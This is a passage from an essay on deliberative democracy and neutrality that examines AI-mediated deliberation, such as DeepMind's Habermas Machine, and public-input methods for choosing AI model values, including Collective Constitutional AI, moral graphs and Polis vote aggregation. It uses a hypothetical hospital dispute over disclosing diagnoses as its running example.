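Young, who made much the same objection, wanted to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument. Greeting means acknowledging the others before disagreeing with them. Rhetoric means fitting one's words to a particular audience, often with feeling or humour. Storytelling lets people explain experiences and values that the others do not share. The Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy* explains that she wanted these additions because people need "ways of speaking across difference" when they have little shared understanding to argue from. Scudder (2015) summarizes Young and Sanders's shared charge that admitting only rational argument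 undermines the neutrality of deliberation and favours people who already have power.

Alexy's rules don't require people to speak calmly, and they expressly let people voice their attitudes, desires and needs. A group that discounts a woman because she is crying has therefore added its own requirement. The requirement to speak in general terms is harder to give up, because norms are general. If a son tells the committee how his father died, somebody must eventually say what follows for other people's fathers. That needn't be the son, and a procedure that lets others help with this step demands less of him than one that ignores him until he has done it himself.

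Young also rejected the idea that people can trade places in imagination, even when they know a good deal about each other. Her essay on what she called asymmetrical reciprocity gives an example from Oregon, where officials surveyed residents by telephone for a plan to ration publicly funded health care. Many able-bodied people said they would rather be dead than live in a wheelchair. They had tried to take the perspective of disabled people but pictured losing what they themselves had, which is not how people who use wheelchairs usually describe their lives. The exercise also did harm by making a prejudice look like a sympathetic judgement, which gave it authority.

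La Caze (2020), in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, explains that for Young, reciprocity expresses moral respect and is asymmetrical because people's life histories and social positions differ so much. Two people can owe each other the same respect even if neither can adopt the other's perspective. Young wanted listeners to ask questions and expect surprises, an attitude she called wonder. La Caze doubts that wonder is the right model and thinks Young's account must also include self-respect. Scudder (2014) argues that appeals to empathy cannot make citizens open to difference, and that people listen more attentively when they feel how different the speaker is from them.

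Young's argument is a strong objection to Kohlberg's musical chairs and to the two doctors' attempts to imagine being the patient. It is a weaker objection to Habermas, because his participants can ask the patient. But (U) still requires each participant to judge whether the others could accept a norm, and Young gives them reason to treat that judgement as provisional until the others confirm it. An organiser who only asks everyone to "imagine you are the patient" is using the method most likely to mislead.

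The usual reply to Sanders and Young is that deliberation can admit the kinds of speech they favour. The political theorist John Dryzek would admit any communication that doesn't coerce people and can connect a particular experience with a more general point. The Taiwanese philosopher Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式* (roughly, "On plural modes of communication in deliberation"), similarly argues that rhetoric and stories that meet minimum standards have a place at many stages of a democratic process and can partly reduce the exclusion Young described.

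Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a chair and 99 citizens, whom a polling company recruited to resemble the population. When they discussed abortion, which the constitution then prohibited in nearly all cases, they first heard facts about law and medicine and later listened to recordings of six people describing their own experience. Muradova interviewed eleven members, most of whom said the assembly had made them more empathetic. A woman in her twenties said that stories in general are "the part that gets you in the guts". She gave the example of an old woman who had ended up in a care home against her will, and thought she could not have learned as much from any statistic.

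These interviews are limited evidence. Muradova began to observe the assembly in September 2017, some months after its last weekend on abortion, so she had to rely on members' memories of those discussions. Researchers were not allowed to ask about members' views on abortion at the start. In a survey midway through, only about 5 percent were completely opposed to liberalization and 41 percent were undecided. Still, 64 percent of members voted for abortion on request, close to the 66 percent of voters who chose to remove the ban in the 2018 referendum, so the assembly's views do not seem to have moved far from the public's.

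One member, a woman in her early fifties, told Muradova that she was still at the conservative end of the issue. But in the voting booth she had pictured another woman in front of her and felt unable to decide for her. In Habermas's terms, she had begun to treat abortion as an ethical question that each woman answers for herself. Supporters of the assembly can see this as perspective-taking at its best. An opponent of abortion could reply that the testimony had led her to concede the point in dispute, because women can describe what a ban did to them but a fetus can't testify. Organisers can balance the witnesses only if everyone whose interests are at stake can testify. So stories make a discussion more neutral among people who can speak, but may also bias it in their favour.

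### Who speaks and who gets an answer

Admitting more kinds of speech doesn't ensure that people will use them. In 2012 Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker published an experiment in which 94 groups of five people had to choose a principle for distributing money. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority rule, they spoke for less than three quarters as long as the men. When such groups had to decide unanimously, the gap disappeared. This counts in favour of Habermas's insistence that agreement needs a yes from each individual, because the men seem to have made room for the women once they needed their consent.

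Participants in a deliberation need answers as well as a chance to speak. Indian law requires villages to hold open assemblies, and in 2019 Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy analysed transcripts of roughly three hundred of them in the state of Tamil Nadu. Women were less likely than men to speak and to set the topic, and officials were less likely to give them a relevant answer. A quota required some councils to have a woman as president. Women in those villages did not speak much more, but they were more likely to get an answer, an effect that counting speeches alone would have missed.

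Deveaux goes beyond differences in style to explain such patterns, arguing that people carry relations of subordination from private life into formally equal discussions. The niece at the hospital may speak fluently and have an excellent argument but still keep quiet because she has to go home with her uncle.

There is also evidence against Sanders. In 2022 Robert Luskin and colleagues examined small-group discussions in 21 Deliberative Polls and found no strong or regular tendency for opinions to move towards those of the men, the better educated and the better off. Domination is therefore not inevitable in deliberation, at least where trained moderators run it and people record their opinions in private. But village assemblies and hospital committees seldom have these safeguards, and the study could include only people who had agreed to come.

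### What an organiser can watch for

Suppose the hospital hires someone to run the committee's meetings and asks her to find out whether they are fair to both communities. Before the first meeting, she should ask everyone she invites a few questions about disclosure. Otherwise she won't know how the people who stayed away differ from those who came. If, as in Finland, over half of one side is missing and only a third of the other, the procedure may require something that one side is unwilling to give. There may also be a more ordinary reason, such as the heavy snow that kept some of Muradova's participants away. The organiser can phone the people who didn't come and ask them why.

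During the meetings the organiser can time the speakers and compare each group's share of the talking with its share of the seats. If the niece says nothing beside her uncle, the organiser can put them in different discussion groups the following week. If the niece then speaks freely, her earlier silence was not due to a lack of arguments.

To see whom the committee listens to, the organiser can record who made each proposal and check which proposals remain in each draft. Poor proposals should be dropped, so it proves little by itself if one group loses more of them than another. She should be more worried if the committee gives reasons for dropping the doctors' proposals but only thanks the families for sharing before dropping theirs. Stories are especially likely to be treated this way, because a committee can admire them without changing its draft.

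Failures of perspective-taking are harder to notice, because people who have misunderstood someone usually feel that they have understood. The organiser could ask each side to write a short account of the other's view and let the other side correct it. For example, the doctors might write that the sons want to hide the truth, and members of the second community might correct this to say that the sons are carrying it for their father. If the doctors make the same mistake a month later, they have probably been relying on their own imagination instead of what they were told.

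She can also compare what people say in the room with what they write in confidence. If everyone raises a hand for the rule but a third of them reject it on paper, the vote shows compliance rather than acceptance. If nearly everyone who changes position moves the same way, she might give the briefing material to someone from the losing side and ask what is missing.

She will learn least about the sons from the records. They have no speaking time and no proposals, and nobody can compare their vote with their private opinion. They appear only on her invitation list, so she has to decide whether to count their absence as missing data or as an answer.

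## An AI system as mediator: the Habermas Machine

An organiser with enough time could visit the sons at home, hear them in private and report what they said to the committee. Professional mediators use this method, called caucus mediation, when the parties to a dispute don't want to sit in one room. They meet each side separately and then propose terms that everyone might accept. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an AI system called the Habermas Machine that does something similar for political disputes.

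### How the machine works

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) present in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, consists of two language models and a voting rule. A session runs as follows:

1. About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph in private, giving a view and usually some reasons.
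2. One model reads all the paragraphs and drafts sixteen possible "group statements".
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings. It compares the drafts two at a time, and a draft that beats each of the others by a majority wins.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
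6. Each participant privately writes a criticism of the selected statement. The models produce revised statements, the participants rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The drafting model was trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the predicting model was trained on how those participants ranked the statements.

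Suppose the hospital tried the Habermas Machine. The niece writes that she would want to hear a diagnosis herself, and her uncle writes that the family should hear it first. Neither sees what the other wrote, only statements meant to represent both their views.

### The results from 2024

In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part, including those whose answers trained the models. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for successful statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, which helped their ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers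 adjusted for length. Outside judges thought the machine's statements were clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time.

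The researchers also measured agreement, by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. It rose by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to one person changing sides in one group out of five. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But they couldn't reply, so the experiment compared the machine with silent reading and not with a conversation. Human mediators also seem to have increased agreement when they wrote the better statement, so the effect may come from caucus mediation rather than from AI.

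In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. Its position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, almost exactly its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, 200 people chosen to resemble the British population met online for three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. As with the meetings in Finland and Dallas, a sceptic could ask whether the process favoured one side. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts, though with so few groups they could have missed a small effect.

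### What researchers have tested since

These experiments used a language model that was already dated in 2024, and a current one would probably write better statements. Later studies have mostly tested related designs. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares 46 human discussions in which a model assisted the group as a whole, assisted members individually, or did not take part. Each group had to find the best candidate using information scattered among its members. Assisting the whole group worked best for bringing out the information that favoured the right candidate. This is useful evidence about pooling facts, but the hospital's committee could still disagree after sharing every fact it has.

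*Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, to spare them most of the work of AI mediation, which still requires participants to read, write and come back. One reason to be careful comes from *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026). The study matched each of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle with a group of AI agents, giving every agent one participant's initial answer. In the closest comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. About a fifth of the human participants had never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always did. An AI representative of one of the sons might therefore join a discussion that he would have stayed out of,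 and agree to something there.

### Endorsement and acceptability

Tessler and colleagues designed the machine to maximize endorsement, meaning how far participants say they personally agree with a statement. (U) instead requires that everyone could freely and jointly accept a norm's effects on each person, and that they could do so for reasons. A rating records how far someone agrees but not why. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even though they don't fully share the view it expresses.

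Others may endorse the same words but understand them differently. If a statement says that "patients' wishes matter most and families should play a central part", the niece may expect the first half to prevail when the two conflict, while her uncle expects the second half to prevail. They would then have agreed on a sentence but not on a norm, like the committee members who voted for a rule about patients who ask with different cases in mind. A system that searches for the most widely acceptable wording may often produce such sentences. Participants can expose the problem in the round of criticism, but only if one of them notices it.

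Habermas held that nobody can agree on another person's behalf. Participants rank the final candidates themselves, so the machine doesn't replace their consent with a forecast, but the model's predictions determine which candidates they see. The model predicts the uncle's ranking from a paragraph he wrote before he had heard anyone else's view. He may never see a proposal that he would have accepted after an hour of discussion with his niece, because he would have disliked it when he wrote the paragraph.

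In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), the political theorist Palomo Hernández argues that the machine treats people's preferences as given, although deliberation is supposed to help people work out what to prefer. He also calls its idea of fairness utilitarian, because it selects the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. That is true of a version from 2022, but the 2024 machine counts rankings and ignores how strongly anyone feels. Under this method, three people in a group of five can get a statement selected that the other two reject, whereas under (U) one well-founded objection is enough to defeat a norm. Majority rule can also discourage outnumbered people from speaking, as it did the women in Karpowitz's experiment.

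### Agreement as the goal

Tessler and colleagues named the machine after Habermas because, as they put it, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for publicity. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project.

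Palomo Hernández explains the misunderstanding by distinguishing between aiming at agreement and producing it. Habermas wants people to argue in a way that leaves them open to being convinced, and in a 2022 essay he called actual consensus "unattainable". A discussion can therefore go well and end in disagreement. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine has failed if it doesn't deliver a statement. He adds that democratic results, topics and procedures must all stay open to challenge. In the experiments, a language model generated questions from examples the researchers had written, and they then removed the questions likely to provoke offensive comments. He acknowledges that this was a feature of the experiments and that a group could give the machine its own questions.

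Another critic, Volpe, accepts in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) that AI can help deliberation, but he questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce and how far it can include different moral outlooks. His concern is people's practical autonomy, their ability to govern their own conduct by reasons.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply to some of these worries in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. They regard the machine's statements as proposals that participants may reject. This largely answers the complaint that the machine closes the debate, since the group can carry on afterwards. It answers the complaint about the goal less well. The machine can return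 a frank account of a disagreement only if it predicts that people will rank this above something more agreeable. Sometimes they would, but if the niece and her uncle most need to know exactly where they disagree, choosing statements by predicted approval seems poorly suited to showing them.

### Participants who never meet

In a session with the machine, nobody has to consider the question from anyone else's point of view, because the models combine the points of view. The uncle might approve a statement that describes his niece's position accurately without ever thinking about what it is like to lie in a ward while everyone else knows.

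This also removes many of the demands that made a meeting hard for some people. The niece can write without her uncle beside her, and he doesn't have to tolerate her questions. A Stoic doesn't have to let anyone's dread affect him. The machine therefore comes closer to neutrality of demands than the committee does, but only by leaving out the exchange that, for Habermas, makes an agreement worth having. It also introduces new demands, because participants have to put their views into short written arguments that the model must read correctly. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. They also concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when participants don't interact, and leave open whether people will stand by an agreement reached without them.

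Participants also get no answers to their criticisms. If the niece writes that the statement misses her point, she receives a new statement that may or may not address it, with no explanation. A human mediator who dropped her point would at least owe her one. As in the Indian village assemblies, a chance to speak does not guarantee a reply. Monti argues from discourse ethics that language models are not communicative agents, so they influence what people decide without having a reciprocal relationship with them.

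*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes changes that could fix some of these problems. Each clause of a statement would carry a record of the contributions behind it. The system would check this record by rewriting the clause without a given contribution and comparing the two versions. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them, every statement would list the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and people would have to ratify the result. The niece could then find out that her sentence had no effect on the draft and object, but she still could not make her uncle answer her.

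### The case for the machine

The strongest argument for the machine is that most people affected by a norm never take part in deliberating about it. Tessler and colleagues appeal to Habermas's own requirement of openness, which a committee of twelve violates. They imagine 1,000 residents divided into 100 online tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the clusters, and anyone could inspect the statements at every level. The hospital could hear from every family it had treated in a year. But Tessler and colleagues have so far tested groups of no more than five, and they acknowledge that in large groups the search for endorsement could yield short, bland statements. Repeated summarizing might also disadvantage a community with one member at each table, because the first round would already have reduced its view to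 a qualification in the statements used by later rounds.

The machine also processes a timid paragraph as readily as a confident one, and it has no information about participants' status, such as who is the eldest son. Participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Many real meetings give people a less equal hearing and put more pressure on them. A critic who compares the machine only with ideal discourse is holding it to a standard that no committee could meet.

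The evidence that the Habermas Machine includes dissent is good but narrow. To calculate the minority's weight, the researchers placed each text on a line running from agreement to disagreement with the proposal. A revised statement can move towards the minority on that line while dropping the minority's reasons. This may hardly matter for a question about the voting age. It matters more for the sons, who think they owe their father silence and don't just favour less disclosure than the doctors do. A statement that recommends "more caution in sharing bad news" would move in their direction but leave out this duty.

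These points support using the machine to prepare for a meeting more than to replace one. It could collect views from people who won't or can't attend and give the committee a draft to argue about. Tessler and colleagues make a similar proposal, that human facilitators edit the machine's drafts before showing them to a group.

### What should such a tool aim at?

On some subjects, even a good draft may be the wrong goal. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss disputes, such as those over abortion, in which each side has a coherent set of values, people's identities are at stake, and there is no principled middle ground to discover. They point out that every tool for deliberation is designed around some measurable stand-in for success, and they call choosing one "the goal problem". For some chatbots, the measure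 is whether a user moves towards the middle of an opinion scale. But a person who goes from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. The eight-point rise in agreement likewise doesn't show why people moved.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues take their own answer from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that an opposing view may be wholly or partly true, and that even a false one helps people understand their own beliefs, which otherwise become "dead dogma". The two sides don't have to converge to gain these benefits. The researchers therefore aim to clarify a user's values, and have built a prototype called CONSIDER for one person at a time. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why and how strongly, and writes a summary for the user to correct. Before the argument starts, another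 agent profiles someone who holds opposing values, so that the opponent won't drift towards the user's way of putting things. A further agent argues from that profile and tries to locate the disagreement, for instance by separating disputes about facts from conflicts between values. At the end, the user receives an analysis of the conversation.

CONSIDER avoids pressing people towards a shared statement, but its goal isn't neutral about how to live either. Mill's argument assumes that an examined belief is better than an unexamined one, and the committee could not tell the sons this without taking sides. The final analysis assesses the user's "epistemic humility", including how far he acknowledged uncertainty. A devout man who listened patiently and remained certain would presumably do badly on this measure. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the design belongs to a liberal tradition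 of individual autonomy and open debate, and that it may be counterproductive where people understand disagreement or moral authority differently. Keeping the tool voluntary reduces this problem, since people who dislike Mill's ideal can choose not to use it.

It is also not known whether CONSIDER works. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and helped identify risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values. Users might treat the exchange as a contest, or come away more entrenched. The model might offer a narrow range of opposing views. People might also come to prefer arguing with software because it is easier than arguing with one another.

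CONSIDER might suit the uncle. He will not let his niece question him in front of others, but he might spend an evening arguing with a program that takes her side, because he would lose no standing by it. It might help him see that she objects to having no say, not to being loved. But the program would present the general case for wanting to know one's diagnosis, and his niece may have reasons which that case leaves out. If he then asked her, CONSIDER would have done what its designers hope for, but if he concluded that he had already heard the other side, she would be worse off, because he would have one more reason not to ask.

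## Choosing an AI model's values by public input

The hospital's committee is drafting one rule for its own hospital, but a company that trains an AI model has to settle thousands of such rules for people it will never meet. Suppose the hospital starts using an AI health assistant that can read test results and answer patients' messages at night. When a patient asks what her scan showed, the assistant will tell her, delay answering or suggest that she bring her family, and the company's training will have made one of these responses likely. Several companies have looked for a procedure that lets the public help them choose these rules.

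### Why developers turn to procedures

The philosophical case for choosing an AI model's values by public input comes largely from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Gabriel separated the technical problem of building values into an AI system from the problem of choosing them. He argued that developers cannot avoid the choice by letting a system learn from human behaviour, because they would still have to decide whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out people they consider cruel or fanatical.

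Gabriel concluded that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, whether or not the principles are true. Borrowing a phrase from Rawls, he called the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical". He thought it very unlikely that any existing moral theory is the whole truth. Even a developer who had found the true morality could not prove it to everyone, since reasonable people keep disagreeing about how to live. If she built it into a model, she would be imposing it on people who reject it.

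He described three ways to look for such principles. Developers could start from what most traditions already accept, perhaps human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Or developers could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

Gabriel changes the question, but the problem of neutrality remains. All three approaches start from the belief that people are "free and equal", which is a moral premise like those of Benhabib and Larmore. The uncle, who thinks the young should not question the old, would reject at least part of it. Gabriel also wanted the process to include the reasoned opinions of everyone "willing to cooperate", and the two sons are not willing. None of this refutes him, because he claimed only that such a process could be fair. But a company that used his argument to call its procedure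 neutral about how to live would be claiming more than he showed.

He was also wary of agreement in wording alone. A 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics found that they converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed on what these words meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Asking members of the public directly seemed a way to do better.

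### Three ways of asking

The first large attempt used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, its "constitution", and learns from those comparisons. Anthropic had written such a list for its own models. In 2023 researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public for another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but could not reply to one another. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support, reworded them as instructions, and trained a model on the resulting 75 principles.

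About half the ideas in the public's list matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's list put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list, in all nine categories tested, and was about as good at language and mathematics. None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. Following them could also produce odd results. Under a principle favoring the response that is "least scary", the model declined to tell a scary story about death, though the people who supported that statement were presumably thinking of menacing machines.

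In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) objected that statements like these are too vague to guide a model. They drew on Charles Taylor, who had argued against Habermas that people judge their options by what they find worthy or admirable, and defined values as the criteria people use in such choices. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans instead of collecting votes on statements. Each interview was about one of three difficult requests, one of which came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and asked what she should do.

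The process ran in four steps:

1. The chatbot asked what an AI model should consider when it replies. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what that person had paid attention to in choices of their own.
2. It turned the answers into a "values card", a title with a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could correct.
3. Participants read short stories, written by the language model GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. They said whether that person had become wiser.
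4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for web pages, under which an arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that is itself highly ranked.

The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought their own value was placed fairly, even if others had judged another value wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work.

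OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several requests. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker evidence for the Spec than it seems, because the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences and may sometimes have ranked answers by what people tend to like instead of by what the Spec requires.

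The first two projects used models that are now long outdated. The survey is closer to current practice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document and collective alignment as one of the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, so the public helps revise rules that the company writes.

### Choices that carry values

The organisers of each project had to make choices that participants did not vote on:

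| | Huang and colleagues | Klingefjord and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | 1,002 US adults who had read about and discussed generative AI | 500 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| What is removed | Duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements; then statements without broad support | Slogans, which become values cards; conflicts that nobody could resolve | Questions outside the chosen requests; preferences that few people shared |
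| How agreement is counted | Estimated agreement in each opinion group, multiplied together | Majority vote on each arrow, then PageRank | Match between people's rankings and a model's reading of the Spec |
| Who may overrule | The researchers, who set the cut-off and the final wording | The researchers, who decide how to use the graph | The company's internal reviewers |

Most of these choices had practical reasons. In pilot tests, people unfamiliar with generative AI had submitted a lot of useless text, so Huang and colleagues screened such people out. But a health assistant will also serve people who have never discussed AI with anyone, and many of them will be old and ill.

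The statements removed in moderation matter more. Moderation reduced the total from 1,127 to 275. "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, was removed on the ground that the model could not do so. That reason holds only as long as a model can only write replies.

The later cut removed two statements that bear directly on the hospital's dispute because neither had broad support across the two opinion groups. One would have had the AI put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other, personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The final list still contains a principle about respecting human autonomy and another about encouraging the common good, so participants gave the model both values without either instruction about which comes first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. The assistant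 still has to reply to the patient, and its answer will depend on whatever else it has learned, even though leaving out the disputed question looks neutral.

The moral graph avoids some of this by asking which value is wiser in a particular context. But an opponent of abortion could make the same objection to its treatment of slogans as to Habermas, because the chatbot treats her claim that abortion is murder as a sign of something else she cares about. The criteria that Klingefjord and colleagues print for the conservative side are about helping the girl find older and wiser people to talk to, and do not mention the fetus. Participants whose first answers sounded ideological were no less likely than others to report that their values card expressed what they cared about, which is some evidence against the objection. However, a woman can recognise herself in a card about wise advice and still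 think it omits the main point.

"Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had an abortion or considered one, rose in the ranking on abortion. By direct votes alone, it slipped slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues take its rise as a sign that their method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. These women know things that others don't, but whether that makes them experts on the whole question is part of the dispute, as it was when Ireland's assembly listened to testimony. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers concede that this makes the method susceptible to the model's bias.

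### One vote, three results

Much depends on how the votes are counted. Suppose 100 people use Polis to choose a disclosure rule for the health assistant. The software finds two opinion groups, of 60 and 40 people, which roughly correspond to the hospital's two communities. Everyone votes on two statements and may agree with both.

| Statement | Group 1 (60 people) | Group 2 (40 people) | Total |
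|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell the patient directly" | 57 agree | 12 agree | 69 |
| "Ask the patient who should be told" | 39 agree | 28 agree | 67 |

A simple majority count favours telling the patient directly, by 69 votes to 67.

Polis also uses a score that takes the groups into account. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of the documentation for Polis, the software first estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree. It divides the number who agree by the number who voted, after adding 1 to the first number and 2 to the second, so that a group with no votes counts as one half. It then multiplies the groups' estimates together:

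- "Tell the patient directly": (57 + 1)/(60 + 2) × (12 + 1)/(40 + 2) ≈ 0.94 × 0.31 ≈ 0.29
- "Ask the patient who should be told": (39 + 1)/(60 + 2) × (28 + 1)/(40 + 2) ≈ 0.65 × 0.69 ≈ 0.45

Asking the patient scores much higher by this measure. The company might instead require 75 percent support in each group. Neither statement would then pass, because telling the patient directly has 95 percent support in group 1 but only 30 percent in group 2, and asking has 65 and 70 percent. Both would also have been left out of the public's constitution, where the lowest score that Huang and colleagues accepted was 0.723. With two groups, that takes about 85 percent support in each. They kept statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a list of similar length. The cutoff resulted from that decision and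 was not chosen as a standard of fairness.

Each method counts the votes correctly and rests on a defensible idea. A majority count gives every vote the same weight and lets the larger group prevail. The Polis score lets a small united group block what everyone else wants, which its designers intended as protection against the tyranny of the majority. The threshold rests on the idea that having no rule is better than having one that many people in either group reject. It comes closest to Habermas's demand that everyone be able to accept a norm, but he wanted people to accept it for reasons, and Polis records only votes. The threshold is also the hardest method to apply here, because an assistant without a rule will still respond in some way.

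The score also depends on how people are grouped. The Computational Democracy Project warns in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to find groups. Suppose another method had divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, perhaps along a difference over privacy. In the first group, 35 favour telling the patient directly and 34 favour asking; in the second, 34 favour telling and 33 favour asking. The totals are unchanged, but telling now scores about 0.47 and asking about 0.44. The second community's objection loses its extra weight because the software no longer counts that community as a group.

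*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis for relying on a single division in this way. It also points out that multiplying the groups' levels of support can favour a statement that most of the larger group does not support. Suppose there is one group of 70 people and one of 30, and two statements that 60 people each support. The first has 60 percent support in each group, so its product is 0.36. The second is supported by all 30 members of the small group but only 30 of the 70 in the large group, so its product is about 0.43, and Polis would rank it higher. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest level of support in any group, so it would rank the first higher.

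Blair and colleagues propose using every statement on the site to divide participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. They would check how well a given statement does on both sides of each division and average the results. In their tests, this method was less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method. It would also make one arbitrary grouping less likely to decide the outcome. But the average still depends on which statements people submit, so a subject with many statements will influence it more than a subject with few.

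### What the compromise assumes

The company will probably be tempted to choose "Ask the patient who should be told", because it has solid support in both groups and seems to let every family keep its own custom. A patient from the first community can ask to hear the news alone, and one from the second can name her eldest son as the person to tell.

But under this rule the patient decides in both cases, whereas the second community wanted the family to decide together. As under the committee's rule, the family has a say only if the patient permits it, and she can withdraw her permission at any time by sending the AI a message. The father whose sons are keeping silent would have to tell the AI that he trusts them.

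The 28 people in group 2 who agreed apparently found this acceptable, and the company should give their view weight. But none of the statements they could vote on expressed what the other 12 believed. If one of them had proposed "Tell the family first", and 30 people in group 2 but only 5 in group 1 had agreed, the statement would have scored about 0.07 and lost by every method. A family also cannot vote as a unit on Polis. Each person casts one vote, alone at a screen, so the voting procedure already assumes that the individual's choice is what counts.

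Letting people choose their own settings doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI expects no single default to satisfy everyone and mentions future work on several sets of defaults. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest personalised models or voting where no wiser value can reconcile the two sides. The hospital's assistant could have a setting for writing to the family first, but somebody would have to switch it on, and the two communities disagree about whether that should be the patient or her relatives.

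The compromise may still be right. The woman who wants to hear her own diagnosis has a strong claim, and a rule that let relatives overrule her would wrong her. The company can defend a rule of asking the patient on that ground, as Forst would, but it cannot say it chose that rule because it is neutral.

### Agents that stand in for the public

Surveys also take time, and few people will sit through one for every rule a company needs. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested AI agents that deliberate in people's place. An agent interviewed each person and then argued for that person's view with other agents, while another model drafted the policy. The researchers hope such agents could take part in far more discussions than people can, including some that depend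 on information a company or government cannot make public.

Anthis and colleagues first let agents write policies on a new problem in AI safety. The agents agreed at the earliest possible point in every discussion, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. This fits Shao's finding that groups of AI agents overstate consensus. To create real conflict, the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for instance, the agents had to weigh limits on government surveillance against three other aims.

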